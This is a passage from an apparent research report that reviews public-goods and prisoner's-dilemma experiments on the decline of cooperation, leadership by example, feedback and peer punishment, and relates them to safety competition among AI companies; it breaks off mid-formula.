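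Burton-Chellew and West then had 216 people put coins into a "black box" without telling them that other people's coins affected what came out. In groups of three with a return of 0.4, where players' own choices controlled 43 percent of the range of their possible earnings, contributions fell from 46 to 15 percent over 16 rounds. Where players controlled only 11 or 12 percent of the range, contributions ended at just over 50 percent. None of the players knew they were in a group, so they could not have been reacting to free riders.

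The comparison across published games is weaker evidence than the black box. Burton-Chellew and West assume that the mix of cooperative types does not depend on the return, but American subjects in Gächter, Lee and Sefton's prisoner's dilemmas reciprocated cooperation less often when defecting paid more. People may therefore match others' contributions less closely when the return is low, which could explain part of the faster fall. It would not explain why seeing others' earnings affects people who already know the rules.

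In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, some of the 616 participants saw only their own earnings after each of nine rounds of the 20-token game, and others saw only what their group had contributed. Contributions fell from 49 to 18 percent among those who saw their earnings, and from 47 to 29 percent among those who saw contributions.

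Contributions fell by about 1 percentage point a round even in groups that saw neither others' contributions nor earnings. They fell by 1.9 points a round in groups that saw only others' contributions, but the difference was not statistically significant. Showing earnings as well made contributions fall 1.5 points a round faster, although anyone who understood the rules could already have calculated those earnings.

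This is the strongest experimental evidence against imperfect matching as the main cause. It does not rule out that imperfect matching plays a moderate role, because only 21 groups played without any information, and the margin of error allows for contributions falling up to 2.2 points a round faster when players can see what others give. Also, only a quarter of the participants knew that the most profitable contribution does not depend on what others do, so the rest had a lot to learn from their earnings.

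Learning cannot be the whole explanation either, because contributions also fall among experienced players. Andreoni cites an experiment by Isaac and Walker in which people who had played before again started with high contributions and then reduced them. *Cooperation over finite horizons* (Ambrus and Pathak, 2011) also describes early cooperation followed by breakdown as a robust pattern among experienced subjects.

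Researchers also disagree about whether experience changes people's willingness to match others' contributions. Fischbacher and Gächter's students filled in similar tables whether they did so before or after the ten rounds. Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral later found that conditional cooperation weakens with experience, which would make the multiplier itself shrink during a game.

### The last round and the restart effect

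The fall could also come from strategic reciprocity, where players give early to encourage others to give, then stop when too few rounds remain to benefit. Andreoni tested this by comparing fixed groups with reshuffled ones, where players have little reason to encourage partners they are about to lose. If strategy explained the early contributions, fixed groups should give more until close to the end. Instead, they gave less in every round, averaging 16.6 tokens against 20.7 in the reshuffled groups. Later experimenters mostly found no significant difference, so his result may have been chance, but even equal contributions are evidence against strategy as the main reason for giving.

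After the tenth round, Andreoni also surprised 35 of the players by telling them there was time for another ten, though he stopped the game after three. In fixed groups, the average contribution returned to within 0.2 tokens of its first-round level and did not drop quickly afterwards. In reshuffled groups, it rose from 9.9 to 14.5 tokens but was down to 5.3 by the third new round. Learning that giving loses money does not explain why contributions rose, because players should not forget that lesson when a restart is announced. Only three fixed groups took part, but later experiments have replicated the restart effect.

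The restart effect is evidence against simple learning, but it doesn't clearly support conditional cooperation. Under Fischbacher and Gächter's rule for expectations, round eleven is like any other round, so conditional cooperators who have just seen others give little should keep giving little. To explain the effect, we have to assume that the announcement of a restart makes them more optimistic about what others will give. Strategic reasoning can explain it without this assumption, because ten more rounds make it worthwhile to encourage the others again, particularly in a group that stays together.

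Burton-Chellew (2022), in *The restart effect in social dilemmas shows humans are self-interested not altruistic*, reproduced the restart effect and then hid contributions from other group members. The effect disappeared, as it should if players contribute more after a restart to influence one another. Conditional cooperators might also have contributed less because they expected less from people whose contributions were hidden. But the effect persisted when subjects knew they were playing with computers programmed to replicate human decisions. Burton-Chellew attributes the effect to both self-interest and mistaken beliefs about the payoffs.

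Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas (2026) found the same pattern in a field study, *Punctuated decline of human cooperation*, which followed 7,108 borrowers in Sierra Leone for up to five years. The borrowers, usually in groups of five, made monthly repayments on a joint loan, and everyone in a group lost access to future credit if the group did not repay in full. The loan was therefore a threshold game rather than a linear one.

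Among groups that took another loan, the share of the scheduled payment made on time fell by 0.64 percentage points a month on average, then rose by 4.24 points when the new loan began. The decline became faster with each new loan. These borrowers had known the rules for years, and the lender set no limit on the number of loans, so neither learning nor a known last round explains the decline well. Payments often increased in the final months of a loan, whereas laboratory contributions usually drop at the end.

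Sabin and colleagues argue that motivation wears off and that a restart renews it for a while. In interviews, borrowers described group members as "lethargic" and "tired of paying". But at a restart, the lender's staff also remind borrowers of their duties, and borrowers receive fresh cash, which makes the first payment easier. To reduce the influence of the cash, Sabin and colleagues also measured how promptly groups made a payment of any size, and promptness rose by 2.87 points. A new loan makes even a small payment easier, so part of the rebound may still be financial.

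### Groups of like-minded players

If matching matters, contributions should hold up among people who match well and know that their partners do too. In *Social Learning and Voluntary Cooperation Among Like-Minded People*, Gächter and Thöni (2005) had students in St. Gallen play a single round in groups of three, with 20 units each and a return of 0.6. They ranked the students by contribution and grouped the top three together, then the next three, and so on. Before playing ten rounds in these new groups, students learned how the sorting worked and what their new partners had given in the single round.

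Sorted groups gave 13.9 units on average, against 9.5 in groups formed at random. Sorting raised the overall average, so it did more than concentrate generous people in a few groups. The most cooperative third of sorted groups gave 18.4 units, against 14.1 in the most cooperative third of random groups, and the median contribution in those sorted groups was still the full 20 in the last round. The middle third of sorted groups gave 15.0, against 9.7 in the middle third of random groups, although both had started at about the same level.

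Players who learn only from their own earnings have no obvious reason to care who their partners are. Burton-Chellew and West object that grouping cooperators together can also change which choice earns the most and how people learn about payoffs. A selfish player may also do well by contributing in a fixed group whose members respond to one another. The effect of sorting players this way therefore shows that group composition matters, but not that the players were fair-minded. Gächter and Thöni also told everyone about the sorting, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of partners' actual behaviour from the reassurance of knowing about the sorting.

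Members of the least cooperative groups had given only 0.8 units in the single round, and Gächter and Thöni expected them to give almost nothing in the repeated game. Instead, they contributed substantial amounts for most of the game, and their contributions collapsed in the last round. This is the pattern we would expect from strategic reciprocity, and it is the clearest sign of end-of-game reasoning in these experiments. Random groups showed some of this reasoning too, with average contributions fairly stable until the eighth round.

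### What would make the fall slow or fast among a few rivals

A single free rider has a large effect in a small group of rivals. If the others give 90 percent of the average they see, one free rider makes the multiplier 0.8 in a group of ten, about 0.68 in a group of five and 0.45 in a group of three. Contributions would fall even faster if companies responded to their closest competitor instead of the average, and that competitor was the free rider.

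Hidden effort has the same effect as imprecise matching. Suppose each rival is willing to match 90 percent of the safety effort it sees, but can see only 80 percent of the others' actual effort. Effort is then multiplied by 0.72 each round, even with no free riders, so it halves in a little over two rounds. Rivals who revise their opinions of one another slowly would cut their effort less after a misleading or disappointing observation, but would also be slower to notice a real improvement.

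Contributions should also fall more slowly if each company has good evidence, before the costly period begins, that the others are willing to contribute. A company that quickly sees how many customers it loses by delaying has more reason to cut back than one that can't easily tell such losses from ordinary changes in the market. Strategic cooperation could last as long as the companies expect to keep dealing with one another, but it would be at risk once one of them expected to gain a lead that the others could never close. A new agreement might restore effort for a time, though in Sierra Leone the effect of each restart wore off faster than that of the one before.

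## Do others follow when one party visibly goes first?

In most experiments others do follow, but they tend to give less than the leader. When one member of a group contributes first and the rest can see the amount, the group usually gives more than a group whose members all choose at once. In the best-known experiment, all the extra income went to the followers. Results also depend on what players can see of one another's contributions and how accurately they can see it.

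### The leadership game

The standard version of this experiment comes from Güth, Levati and colleagues (2006), *Leading by example with and without exclusion power in voluntary contribution experiments*. Four players with 25 tokens each stayed together for 16 rounds, and each token in the pot paid 0.4 to every member. One player, the leader, contributed first. The other three saw the amount and then contributed simultaneously. In the basic version, the leader had no other power over them.

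Selfish followers would still give nothing, so a leader who expected them to be selfish would have no reason to give either.

*Leading-by-example* (Eisenkopf and Kölpin, 2023) collects the individual decisions from Güth and colleagues' experiment and 13 others. In Güth and colleagues' data, players without a leader gave 40.2 percent of their tokens. When one player led throughout, leaders gave 61.1 percent and followers gave 49.5 percent.

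| Player | Tokens given, out of 25 | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|
| Member of a group without a leader | 10.1 | 31.0 |
| Leader | 15.3 | 30.7 |
| Follower | 12.4 | 33.6 |

The average leader earned slightly less than she would have in a group without a leader, while each follower earned about 2.6 tokens more. Researchers call this the leader's curse.

Across all 14 experiments, leaders gave 59.6 percent of their tokens and followers gave 47.8 percent, compared with 37.9 percent in groups without a leader. After allowing for differences between the experiments, Eisenkopf and Kölpin estimate that having a leader raises contributions by 11 percentage points. They included only experiments with randomly chosen leaders, because people who volunteer to lead may be unusually cooperative.

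### How much followers give per token

According to the same meta-analysis, followers give about 0.7 of a token more for each extra token a leader gives, which is enough to make leading profitable at the margin. With three followers and a return of 0.4, a leader breaks even when each follower adds half a token, and at 0.7 she gets back 1.24 for each token she gives.

However, the figure of 0.7 probably overstates the effect of a leader's token on what followers give. The same people play together for ten rounds or more, so a leader with generous followers learns to give more. Also, in groups of generous people, leaders and followers both give a lot. Either would strengthen the correlation even if followers ignored what the leader gave.

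A comparison with leaderless groups gives a lower figure. In Güth and colleagues' experiment, leaders gave 20.9 percentage points more than players without a leader, and followers gave 9.3 points more. Followers therefore gave about 0.45 of a point more for each extra point from the leader, which would return 0.94 of a token to the leader for every token she gave. This estimate is rough too, since having a leader may affect followers in ways that don't depend on how much the leader gives. But it is consistent with the small loss in the table and suggests that leading by example comes close to breaking even.

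The strategy method avoids the problem of leaders reacting to followers, because followers fix their replies in advance. Gächter, Nosenzo, Renner and Sefton used it in *Who Makes a Good Leader?* (2012) and found that followers' contributions rose with the leader's. Groups did best when their leader was cooperative. Cooperative leaders expected more from their followers than uncooperative leaders did, but they also gave more than uncooperative leaders with the same expectations.

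### When leadership raises the total

The gain varied widely between experiments. The table shows the 12 comparisons in Eisenkopf and Kölpin's data, ordered by how much groups gave without a leader.

| Where the experiment took place | Given without a leader | Given with a leader |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 14% | 37% |
| Hamburg, monitoring experiment | 24% | 50% |
| Konstanz | 30% | 61% |
| Magdeburg | 35% | 52% |
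| Munich | 36% | 43% |
| Hamburg, groups of three | 38% | 52% |
| Jena, Güth and colleagues | 40% | 52% |
| Jena, leaders imposed in a set order | 40% | 35% |
| Erfurt | 51% | 48% |
| Aachen | 56% | 49% |
| United States | 68% | 73% |
| Hamburg, groups of six | 77% | 73% |

Leadership raised contributions in seven of the eight comparisons where leaderless groups gave less than half. Where leaderless groups already gave more than half, leadership made little difference or was associated with slightly lower contributions. A leader may have less room to raise contributions in a group that already cooperates. Chance probably also explains some of the pattern, because most of these comparisons used fewer than 20 groups per condition. If the leaderless groups happen to be unusually generous, leadership will seem not to help.

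Group size may also matter. Eisenkopf and Kölpin's estimates imply that followers add about 0.75 of a token for each token from the leader in groups of three, but only 0.54 in groups of six. The gain in contributions from having a leader also falls, from 17 points to almost nothing. They warn that this evidence is limited, because most of the experiments used groups of three or four, and the groups of six gave more than two thirds of their tokens even without a leader.

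Their theoretical model offers one reason to expect the effect anyway. Players in it give everything or nothing, and conditional cooperators are willing to give only if they expect few enough free riders. When the leader contributes, the followers know that at least one other player is not a free rider. They can then tolerate a larger share of free riders among the rest, by a factor of

(n − 1) / (n − 2)

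where n is the size of the group. The factor is 2 in a group of three, 1.5 in a group of four and only 1.125 in a group of ten. A company that makes a visible safety effort thus tells its rivals more about what they can expect if it has two rivals than if it has nine.

### Volunteers and imposed leaders

The Jena experiment with imposed leaders comes from *The dos and don'ts of leadership in sequential public goods experiments* (Rivas and Sutter, 2008), which also let players volunteer to lead. In the volunteer groups, anyone could go first during the opening 60 seconds of a round. If nobody did, all four players chose at once. The experimenters then imposed the same order of leaders on new groups. For example, if player 3 had volunteered in round five of the original group, player 3 had to lead in round five of the new one.

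Groups with volunteer leaders gave an average of 15.7 out of 25 tokens over 16 rounds, compared with 8.7 in groups with imposed leaders and 10.0 in groups without a leader. The groups without a leader were the same 14 that Güth and colleagues had used, so the two Jena rows in the table are not independent.

Followers may respond better to someone who chose to lead, because they can infer more about that person's intentions from a free choice. Alternatively, the volunteers may have been more cooperative than the people forced to lead. The experiment copied the order of the leaders but not their personalities, so it can't fully separate these explanations.

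Going first seems to be essential. In another treatment, the leader chose her contribution after seeing what the other three gave. These groups averaged 10.9 tokens, about the same as groups without a leader. A company that promises to decide on its safety effort after its rivals have decided on theirs would be in a similar position.

Groups often failed to agree on having a leader, even though it would have raised their total earnings. After round 16, Rivas and Sutter asked the volunteer groups whether to keep allowing leaders for the next four rounds, which required all four votes. Only 41 percent of groups agreed, rising to 59 percent in a second vote four rounds later. Güth and colleagues also found that only a minority of groups installed a leader. The unanimity rule exaggerates the opposition, however. If four out of five members are in favour and they vote independently, only 41 percent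 of groups will agree.

### When leaders give up

A leader whose followers keep giving less than she does has a reason to give less herself. Gächter and Renner, who ran the Erfurt experiment, found that leaders behaved almost exactly like conditional cooperators, giving what they believed their followers would give. If followers always give less than the leader, and she learns to expect it, her contributions should shrink from round to round.

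In the pooled data, contributions in groups with a leader fell slowly, by about 0.7 percentage points a round. Leaders' contributions fell no faster than followers', and the gap between them stayed at roughly ten points. In Eisenkopf and Kölpin's regression, contributions in groups without a leader fell by about 1.2 points a round, but the difference between the two rates is no longer statistically significant if one of the Hamburg experiments is left out. The evidence that leaders raise contributions is therefore stronger than the evidence that they keep contributions from falling.

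Leaders may have a good reason to continue despite the gap. In Eisenkopf and Kölpin's model, where conditional cooperators copy the leader, she does better by contributing if the share of free riders she expects is below

(m × n − 1) / (α + m × (n − 1))

Here m is the return per token and α measures how much the leader dislikes earning less than others. With four players, a return of 0.4 and α equal to 1, the limit is 27 percent. The formula has no term for guilt about earning more than others, so a leader who cares little about fairness to her followers may still contribute if enough of them will copy her.

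By the same reasoning, she should stop once she expects more free riders than this. Followers' early responses could therefore matter a great deal. Gächter and Renner also found that a leader's initial contribution had a strong effect, but that followers later paid more attention to one another than to the leader. If a leader starts low and tries to make up for it afterwards, the group may already have settled into giving little.

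Replacing the leader every round may weaken the effect. In the pooled data, groups with a permanent leader gave 13 to 17 percentage points more than groups with changing leaders. But Güth and colleagues compared the two arrangements directly and found no significant difference. Their comparison is better evidence because they kept the rest of the game the same.

### Contributing in small steps

Leaders risk less if they can contribute a little, wait for a response and then decide whether to continue. Levati and Zultan (2009), in *Cycles of conditional cooperation in a real-time voluntary contribution mechanism*, had 144 students in Jena play four three-minute rounds in groups of four. Players clicked a button to add one token at a time to the pot and could not take tokens back. Two members of each group started with 15 tokens and two with 5, and every member received 0.5 tokens for each token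 in the pot.

In half the groups, players could see each other's contributions as they came in. The other groups saw them only at the end of the round. Groups with live information gave 24.9 tokens out of 40 on average, and the others gave 19.8. Players gave nothing in 3 percent of cases with live information, compared with 15 percent without it.

Players with live information waited 15 to 22 seconds on average between one token and the next, while the others waited 4 to 9 seconds. Levati and Zultan counted how many group members, including the player, contributed between a player's successive tokens. They compared the results with 30,000 simulations in which the same players gave the same amounts in a random order. The players with 5 tokens waited for others more than in any of the simulations, and those with 15 tokens waited more than in all but 53.

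This is good evidence of conditional cooperation because players were reacting to real contributions rather than filling in a table, but we can't tell from it why they waited. Some may have wanted to be fair, and others may have hoped to get the group to contribute more. Since everyone could still respond before the round ended, even a selfish player had a reason to give a token if she expected others to give enough in response.

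Strictly selfish players would not get even this far if each knew that the others were selfish too. Whoever made the last contribution would be better off keeping it, so nobody would make it. The contribution before that would then be the last, and the same reasoning rules out each one back to the first token.

A richer player made the first contribution in 50 of the 72 rounds with live information, compared with 29 of the 72 without it. The richer players also accounted for most of the increase in giving, contributing 8.6 tokens with live information and 6.2 without it. The poorer players gave just under 4 tokens in both cases.

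Contributions still fell over the four rounds, by almost one token per player each round. But after accounting for the lower amounts, Levati and Zultan found no significant change in how much players waited for one another. People were still reciprocating, but they were contributing less.

Companies can also increase some kinds of safety effort in steps. A company might extend its testing by a week and see whether its rivals respond before extending it again, so it would lose little if they didn't. This works less well for a single large commitment, such as delaying an entire training run, especially if rivals take months to respond.

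### Showing contributions or earnings

Suppose the four players in the 20-token game give 20, 15, 10 and 0 tokens. The pot of 45 tokens pays each player 18, so with the tokens they kept, they earn 18, 23, 28 and 38. Ranking the players by earnings instead of contributions moves the free rider from last place to first. Anyone who understands the rules can work out one list from the other, but which list players see affects their behaviour.

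Nikiforakis (2010), in *Feedback, punishment and cooperation in public good experiments*, compared feedback about earnings with feedback about contributions in games where players could pay to reduce one another's earnings. Subjects who saw what the others had earned cooperated significantly less than subjects who saw what the others had contributed, and their groups did worse overall, even though the incentives were identical. Nikiforakis suggests that the feedback influences which standard a group adopts. Players who see contributions can agree on a fair amount to contribute, while players who see earnings have a different figure to go by.

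Bigoni and Suetens (2012), in *Feedback and dynamics in public good experiments*, also found lower contributions when players received information about earnings. In some of their treatments, players could choose whether to see individual contributions or individual earnings. The people most inclined to contribute were more interested in others' contributions, and they more often imitated the highest contributor. Such people need to know that somebody gave a lot, and an average can hide that. An average of 10 tokens among three others may mean that all three gave 10, or that two gave 15 and one gave nothing.

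An earlier version of the paper, *Ignorance is not always Bliss*, reports that contributions fell more slowly when players saw individual contributions and earnings as well as the group total. So individual figures can help even when they include earnings. But in the nine-round experiment by Burton-Chellew and Guérin, contributions fell at least as fast when players could see what their group had given as when they saw nothing. The benefit of more information probably depends on whether players see someone worth imitating or mostly free riders.

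Outsiders can see a good deal of what AI companies gain from competing, including revenue, user numbers, and model rankings. They see much less of what the companies contribute to safety, such as staff time, computing power, and weeks of delay. If executives respond to information as these subjects did, publishing each company's safety contributions should encourage more matching than publishing an industry average. However, companies already watch their rivals' gains closely, whereas researchers in the laboratory could leave earnings off the screen.

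### Cooperation when players misread each other

The subjects in all these experiments saw exact figures, but a company may have to judge a rival's safety effort from incomplete or misleading signs. Economists have studied this problem mainly with repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which players sometimes see an action that the other player did not take.

In a 2012 experiment by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, a computer reversed each player's choice one time in eight. Players saw their partner's choice only after any reversal, so they didn't know what the partner had intended. Each round had a seven in eight chance of leading to another, so games lasted eight rounds on average.

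When cooperation gave the partner four times what it cost, errors reduced the share of rounds in which subjects cooperated from nearly 80 percent to about 60 percent. When it gave only one and a half times the cost, subjects playing with errors cooperated in about a third of rounds.

The most successful strategies in the high-gain versions were lenient: they did not retaliate the first time a partner appeared to defect. Many were also forgiving, returning to cooperation after a period of retaliation. Leniency helps players avoid punishing partners for mistakes. Suppose a partner always intends to cooperate, but one choice in eight comes out wrong. Over eight rounds, there is a 66 percent chance of at least one apparent defection, so a player who retaliates at once will usually punish a cooperative partner. A player who waits for two apparent defections in a row will do so only about 10 percent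 of the time.

The drawback of leniency is that a partner who defects only now and then will mostly escape retaliation. Leniency suits situations where errors are common and each defection does limited damage. A company might reasonably overlook one disappointing safety report from a rival, but it would be more reluctant if a single defection could give that rival a permanent lead.

It also matters whether both players see the same mistaken information. A 2019 paper by Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette compared three versions of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the first, players saw each other's actions accurately. In the second, both players saw the same signals, which were sometimes wrong. In the third, each player received a separate signal about the other and did not know what the other had seen.

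Private signals make retaliation hard to recognize. If Anna wrongly sees Ben defect and defects in response, it looks to Ben as if she defected first. With public signals, he would at least know what she saw. Subjects nevertheless sustained cooperation in all three versions. When the signals were unreliable, they did so by using more complex and more lenient strategies, which offset some of the harm from errors.

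The errors in both experiments were random, so a player had no reason to suspect the partner of causing them. But a company can influence what its rivals learn about it and has a motive to exaggerate its safety effort. Rivals who know this may be less willing to give it the benefit of the doubt.

### Announced, partly checked and independently checked effort

In the leadership game, the leader has already contributed when followers respond. A company that announces a pause or a larger safety budget has only made a promise, so the leadership experiments don't show how rivals would respond to the announcement alone. Suppose followers would add 0.7 of a token for each token they believed the leader had given. In the game with three followers and a return of 0.4, the leader would break even only if followers believed at least 71 percent of what she announced. At the lower estimate of 0.45, she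 would make a small loss even if they believed all of it.

When rivals can check only part of a company's safety effort, the situation is closer to the prisoner's dilemmas with errors. A company might publish the results of some safety tests but not others, and its rivals might mistake an engineering delay for restraint or overlook safety work it did in private. If each rival relies on its own contacts and rumours, the signals are private as well as unreliable, and one company's response to a supposed breach may look to the others like the original breach. Subjects in the experiments coped with errors by being patient, but patience is harder to recommend when more than a few dollars are at stake.

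An outside assessor who publishes the same findings for everyone provides a public signal, even if it is sometimes wrong. Better access should make errors rarer, and one way to provide it is through embedded evaluators, which Anthropic introduced in October 2026. These are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a company. If they confirm that a company has already spent the money or accepted the delay, its rivals are in much the same position as followers who have seen the leader's contribution. Rivals would learn less about the company's effort from a finding that its models are safe, since a company might get a good result with little work or a poor one after a great deal.

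## What does punishment add, and what else keeps contributions up?

Punishment lets contributors fine a free rider without cutting their own contributions, which would hurt everyone else in the group. In the best-known experiments, it more than doubled contributions. But it also destroys money, so groups often earn less in short games than they would without it. It works badly when players punish the wrong people, retaliate or misread one another. Cooperation can also last without punishment, especially if players expect many more rounds together or can talk.

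### The punishment stage

Peer punishment means paying to reduce another player's earnings after seeing what that player contributed. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, added it to the 20-token game as a second stage. After all four players had contributed, each saw the others' contributions and could assign up to ten points to each other player. Each point took away 10 percent of the target's earnings from that round. One point cost the punisher 1 token, two cost 2, three cost 4, and ten cost 30.

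Suppose three players give all 20 tokens and the fourth gives nothing. She earns 44 tokens, compared with the 32 she would have earned by contributing all 20. If each of the others assigns her one punishment point, she loses 30 percent, leaving her with 30.8, which is less than she would have earned by contributing. Each punisher spends 1 of their 24 tokens.

A selfish player would not spend a token to punish someone she will never meet again. If all players are selfish and know that the others are too, nobody punishes or expects to be punished, so contributions should be zero with or without the punishment stage.

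### Fixed and changing groups

Fehr and Gächter's 112 students each played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Some stayed in the same group, and a computer reshuffled the others into new groups after every round.

| Groups | Punishment | Average contribution | Contribution in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing | No | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Changing | Yes | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| Fixed | No | 7.5 | 3.2 |
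| Fixed | Yes | 17.0 | 18.2 |

In fixed groups with punishment, 82.5 percent of the students gave all 20 tokens in the last round. Without punishment, 53 percent of the same students gave nothing.

Contributions jumped as soon as the experimenters introduced the punishment stage and dropped as soon as they removed it, so players were responding to the threat before anyone had carried it out. Members of fixed groups who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average, which cost them about two thirds of their earnings. After being punished, low contributors in fixed groups gave more in the next round 89 percent of the time. Some of them would probably have done so anyway, since a very low contribution has little room to fall further.

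Students in changing groups had a tiny chance of meeting again, which might have given them a selfish reason to punish. So Fehr and Gächter ran two more sessions in which no two students met twice, and contributions were not significantly different. In 2002 they reported the same contrast from another experiment and called the behaviour altruistic punishment, because the punisher pays and other people benefit if the free rider then contributes more. They think the immediate motive is anger. When they asked students to imagine meeting someone who had given 2 tokens while the rest gave 14 to 18, the median anger rating was 6 out of 7.

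### Earnings in short and long games

In most later experiments, a punisher pays 1 token to take 3 from the target, so each point destroys 4 tokens. A contributed token creates a net gain for the group of n × m − 1, which is 0.6 in the 20-token game. Punishment therefore makes the group richer only if

extra tokens contributed × (n × m − 1) > 4 × points assigned

In that game, each punishment point has to raise contributions by about 6.7 tokens to break even. A point can easily do that if it turns a free rider into a contributor for many rounds, but a point assigned in the last round can't raise contributions at all.

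In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, first-round earnings were about 40 percent lower when players could punish each other than when they couldn't. Groups that could punish were ahead of those that couldn't by the fourth round if their members stayed the same, and by the ninth if their members changed. Engelmann and Nikiforakis cite several other short experiments in which groups often earned less when players could punish.

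Gächter, Renner and Sefton extended the game to 50 rounds in *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment* (2008), which a news report, *The benefits of punishment* (2008), describes as a test of whether earlier experiments had been too short. According to Ambrus and Greiner's *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment* (2011), punishment's costs outweighed its benefits for roughly the first ten rounds, and then groups kept contributing a lot with little punishment. Gächter explained to the journalist Bryner, in *Threat of Punishment Works, Study Suggests*, that by then free riders knew punishers were around, so the threat was usually enough.

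Earnings fell again in the fiftieth and final round. National Geographic's *Why punishment is worth it in the end* describes players "trying their luck or punishing with impunity" when no more rounds remained. Gächter thought this ending was unlike real interactions, which seldom have a known last day.

### Punishing people who contribute

In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter ran the same ten-round game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Students punished free riders to a broadly similar degree everywhere, but in some cities they also punished people who had given at least as much as the punisher. This antisocial punishment was rare in Boston and Melbourne and common in Muscat and Athens.

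Punishment widened the differences between cities, and in some it did not raise cooperation at all. With punishment, average contributions ranged from 29 percent of the tokens in the least cooperative city to 90 percent in the most cooperative, a ratio of 3.1, compared with about 2.3 without punishment.

Where antisocial punishment was common, punishing low contributors did less to make them give more (the correlation across the 16 cities was −0.87). This makes sense, because a player who expects to lose money whatever she gives has less reason to give more. Herrmann and colleagues found more antisocial punishment in countries with a weak rule of law and weak norms against behaviour such as tax evasion. With only 16 groups of students, we can't tell whether either condition causes antisocial punishment, but the results are a good reason not to generalise from Zurich or Boston.

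Antisocial punishment is partly revenge. In most of the cities, players who lost points in one round punished contributors more in the next. But antisocial punishment also occurs in one-round games, where players have nothing to avenge. Cheung (2011), in *New Insights into Conditional Cooperation and Punishment from a Strategy Method Experiment*, asked students in groups of three how they would punish the other two members for each possible pair of contributions. Non-contributors who punished antisocially expected nearly three times as much punishment as non-contributors who punished nobody. Cheung suggests they were retaliating in advance. In a revised version of the paper, he adds that very few students singled out the higher contributors, so resentment of do-gooders seems a less likely motive.

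### Retaliation

Fehr and Gächter's players never learned who had punished them and could not respond within the round. Nikiforakis (2008), in *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, let players punish back. Cooperators became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups without a punishment stage. The 2004 version of the paper reports that contributions declined in both fixed and changing groups, and that players wasted money on feuds.

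More rounds don't necessarily solve this problem. When Engelmann and Nikiforakis let players retaliate in a long game, they found no evidence that group earnings rose over time relative to groups without punishment. The benefits that appear over 50 rounds may therefore depend on rules that protect punishers from retaliation.

In another experiment that allowed retaliation, only a few groups achieved lasting cooperation. In the successful groups, players punished cautiously and the people they punished did not retaliate. Heavy punishment in the first round often provoked retaliation, but free riding spread in groups that did not punish at all.

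Companies would find it harder than laboratory players do to stay anonymous. A developer that publicly accuses a rival of skipping safety tests, or stops sharing safety research with it, can expect the rival to know who did it and to respond.

### Errors in what players see

Ambrus and Greiner tested what happens when players sometimes punish by mistake. Their 339 subjects played 50 rounds in groups of three, with a return of 0.5, and gave either all 20 tokens or none in each round. In half the conditions, each contribution had a 10 percent chance of appearing on the public record as no contribution. At that error rate, even if all three members always contribute, at least one will look like a free rider in 27 percent of rounds.

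Punishment cost 1 token per point and took either 3 or 6 tokens from the target.

| Public record | Tokens lost per point | Average contribution | Points assigned per player | Net earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | No punishment | 5.6 | – | 22.8 |
| Accurate | 3 | 12.4 | 0.64 | 23.7 |
| Accurate | 6 | 17.6 | 0.48 | 25.5 |
| Errors | No punishment | 4.0 | – | 22.0 |
| Errors | 3 | 9.6 | 1.45 | 19.1 |
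| Errors | 6 | 16.0 | 0.65 | 23.5 |

With errors and the milder punishment, players gave 5.6 tokens more than they did without punishment, which was worth 2.8 tokens to each player. But players also assigned 1.45 punishment points each per round, which destroyed almost 6 tokens, so they ended up about 3 tokens poorer than they were without punishment.

When the record contained errors, earnings did not differ significantly between groups that could use the milder punishment and groups that could not punish, though each condition had only about 20 groups. Ambrus and Greiner conclude that the milder punishment significantly reduced earnings in this case, but it is safer to conclude that it brought no gain. Errors did significantly lower earnings in groups that could use it.

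One reason is that contributors who had lost points were less likely to contribute in the next round. Punishment also did less to change the behaviour of real free riders, perhaps because they thought they might lose points even if they contributed. The harsher punishment kept contributions high despite the errors, but it did not clearly raise earnings above those of groups without punishment. It also caused heavy losses for some people who had done nothing wrong.

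For AI developers, the result is a reason to improve what rivals can see before making penalties harsher.

### Who punishes

In Cheung's one-round game, half the students were willing to punish in at least one case. Paying to punish a free rider is itself a contribution to the group, so the punishers might be the conditional cooperators. Weber, Weisel and Gächter (2018), in *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment*, tested this by first sorting people with the strategy method and then having them play a single round with strangers.

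Without punishment, free riders gave 1.9 tokens on average and conditional cooperators gave 7.4. With punishment, free riders gave nearly as much as conditional cooperators. Free riders also punished others, which contradicts the idea that only conditional cooperators do. Among people who met someone who had given less than they had, 57 percent of free riders and 44 percent of conditional cooperators paid to punish that person. The difference was not significant, but with only 46 people in the comparison, the test could have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

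Conditional cooperators and free riders may have different motives for punishing. Both punished more when they felt angrier. Among free riders, punishment also went with envy and jealousy, and Weber and colleagues suggest that free riders may be trying to narrow the earnings gap as well as enforce a norm. Conditional cooperators were more likely to punish a low contributor when the rest of the group had given a lot, while free riders were less likely to. A company that makes no voluntary safety effort might likewise support penalties for a rival that does even less, if the rival is getting ahead.

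How severely people punish can also depend on what others do. Li, Molleman and van Dolder (2020), in *Conditional punishment*, had 999 people play a prisoner's dilemma in which they could punish a partner who defected. Some chose their punishment according to how many people in an earlier group had cooperated, and others according to how severely people in that group had punished. Those who punished more when more people had cooperated assigned 1.6 points on average when hardly anyone had cooperated and 6.3 when nearly everyone had.

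This makes punishment scarce where a group needs it most, at the start. In Li and colleagues' model, cooperation prevails in the long run if

share who always punish + ½ × share who punish conditionally > ½

If 30 percent of people always punish defectors, more than 40 percent must punish when enough others cooperate or punish. The exact figures depend on the assumption that people change their behaviour once they believe more than half of the others are cooperating or punishing. In the experiment, between 36 and 45 percent of participants never punished.

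### The expectation of future dealings

Players can also punish a free rider without paying a fee, by no longer cooperating. For example, in a two-player repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs of the 20-token game, each player gets 32 if both cooperate and 20 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 44 and the other player gets 8. After each round, another follows with probability δ. Both players plan to cooperate until one of them defects, and then to defect for good.

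A player who keeps cooperating expects 32 + 32δ + 32δ² + …, which adds up to 32 / (1 − δ). If she defects now, she gets 44 once and 20 in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good when

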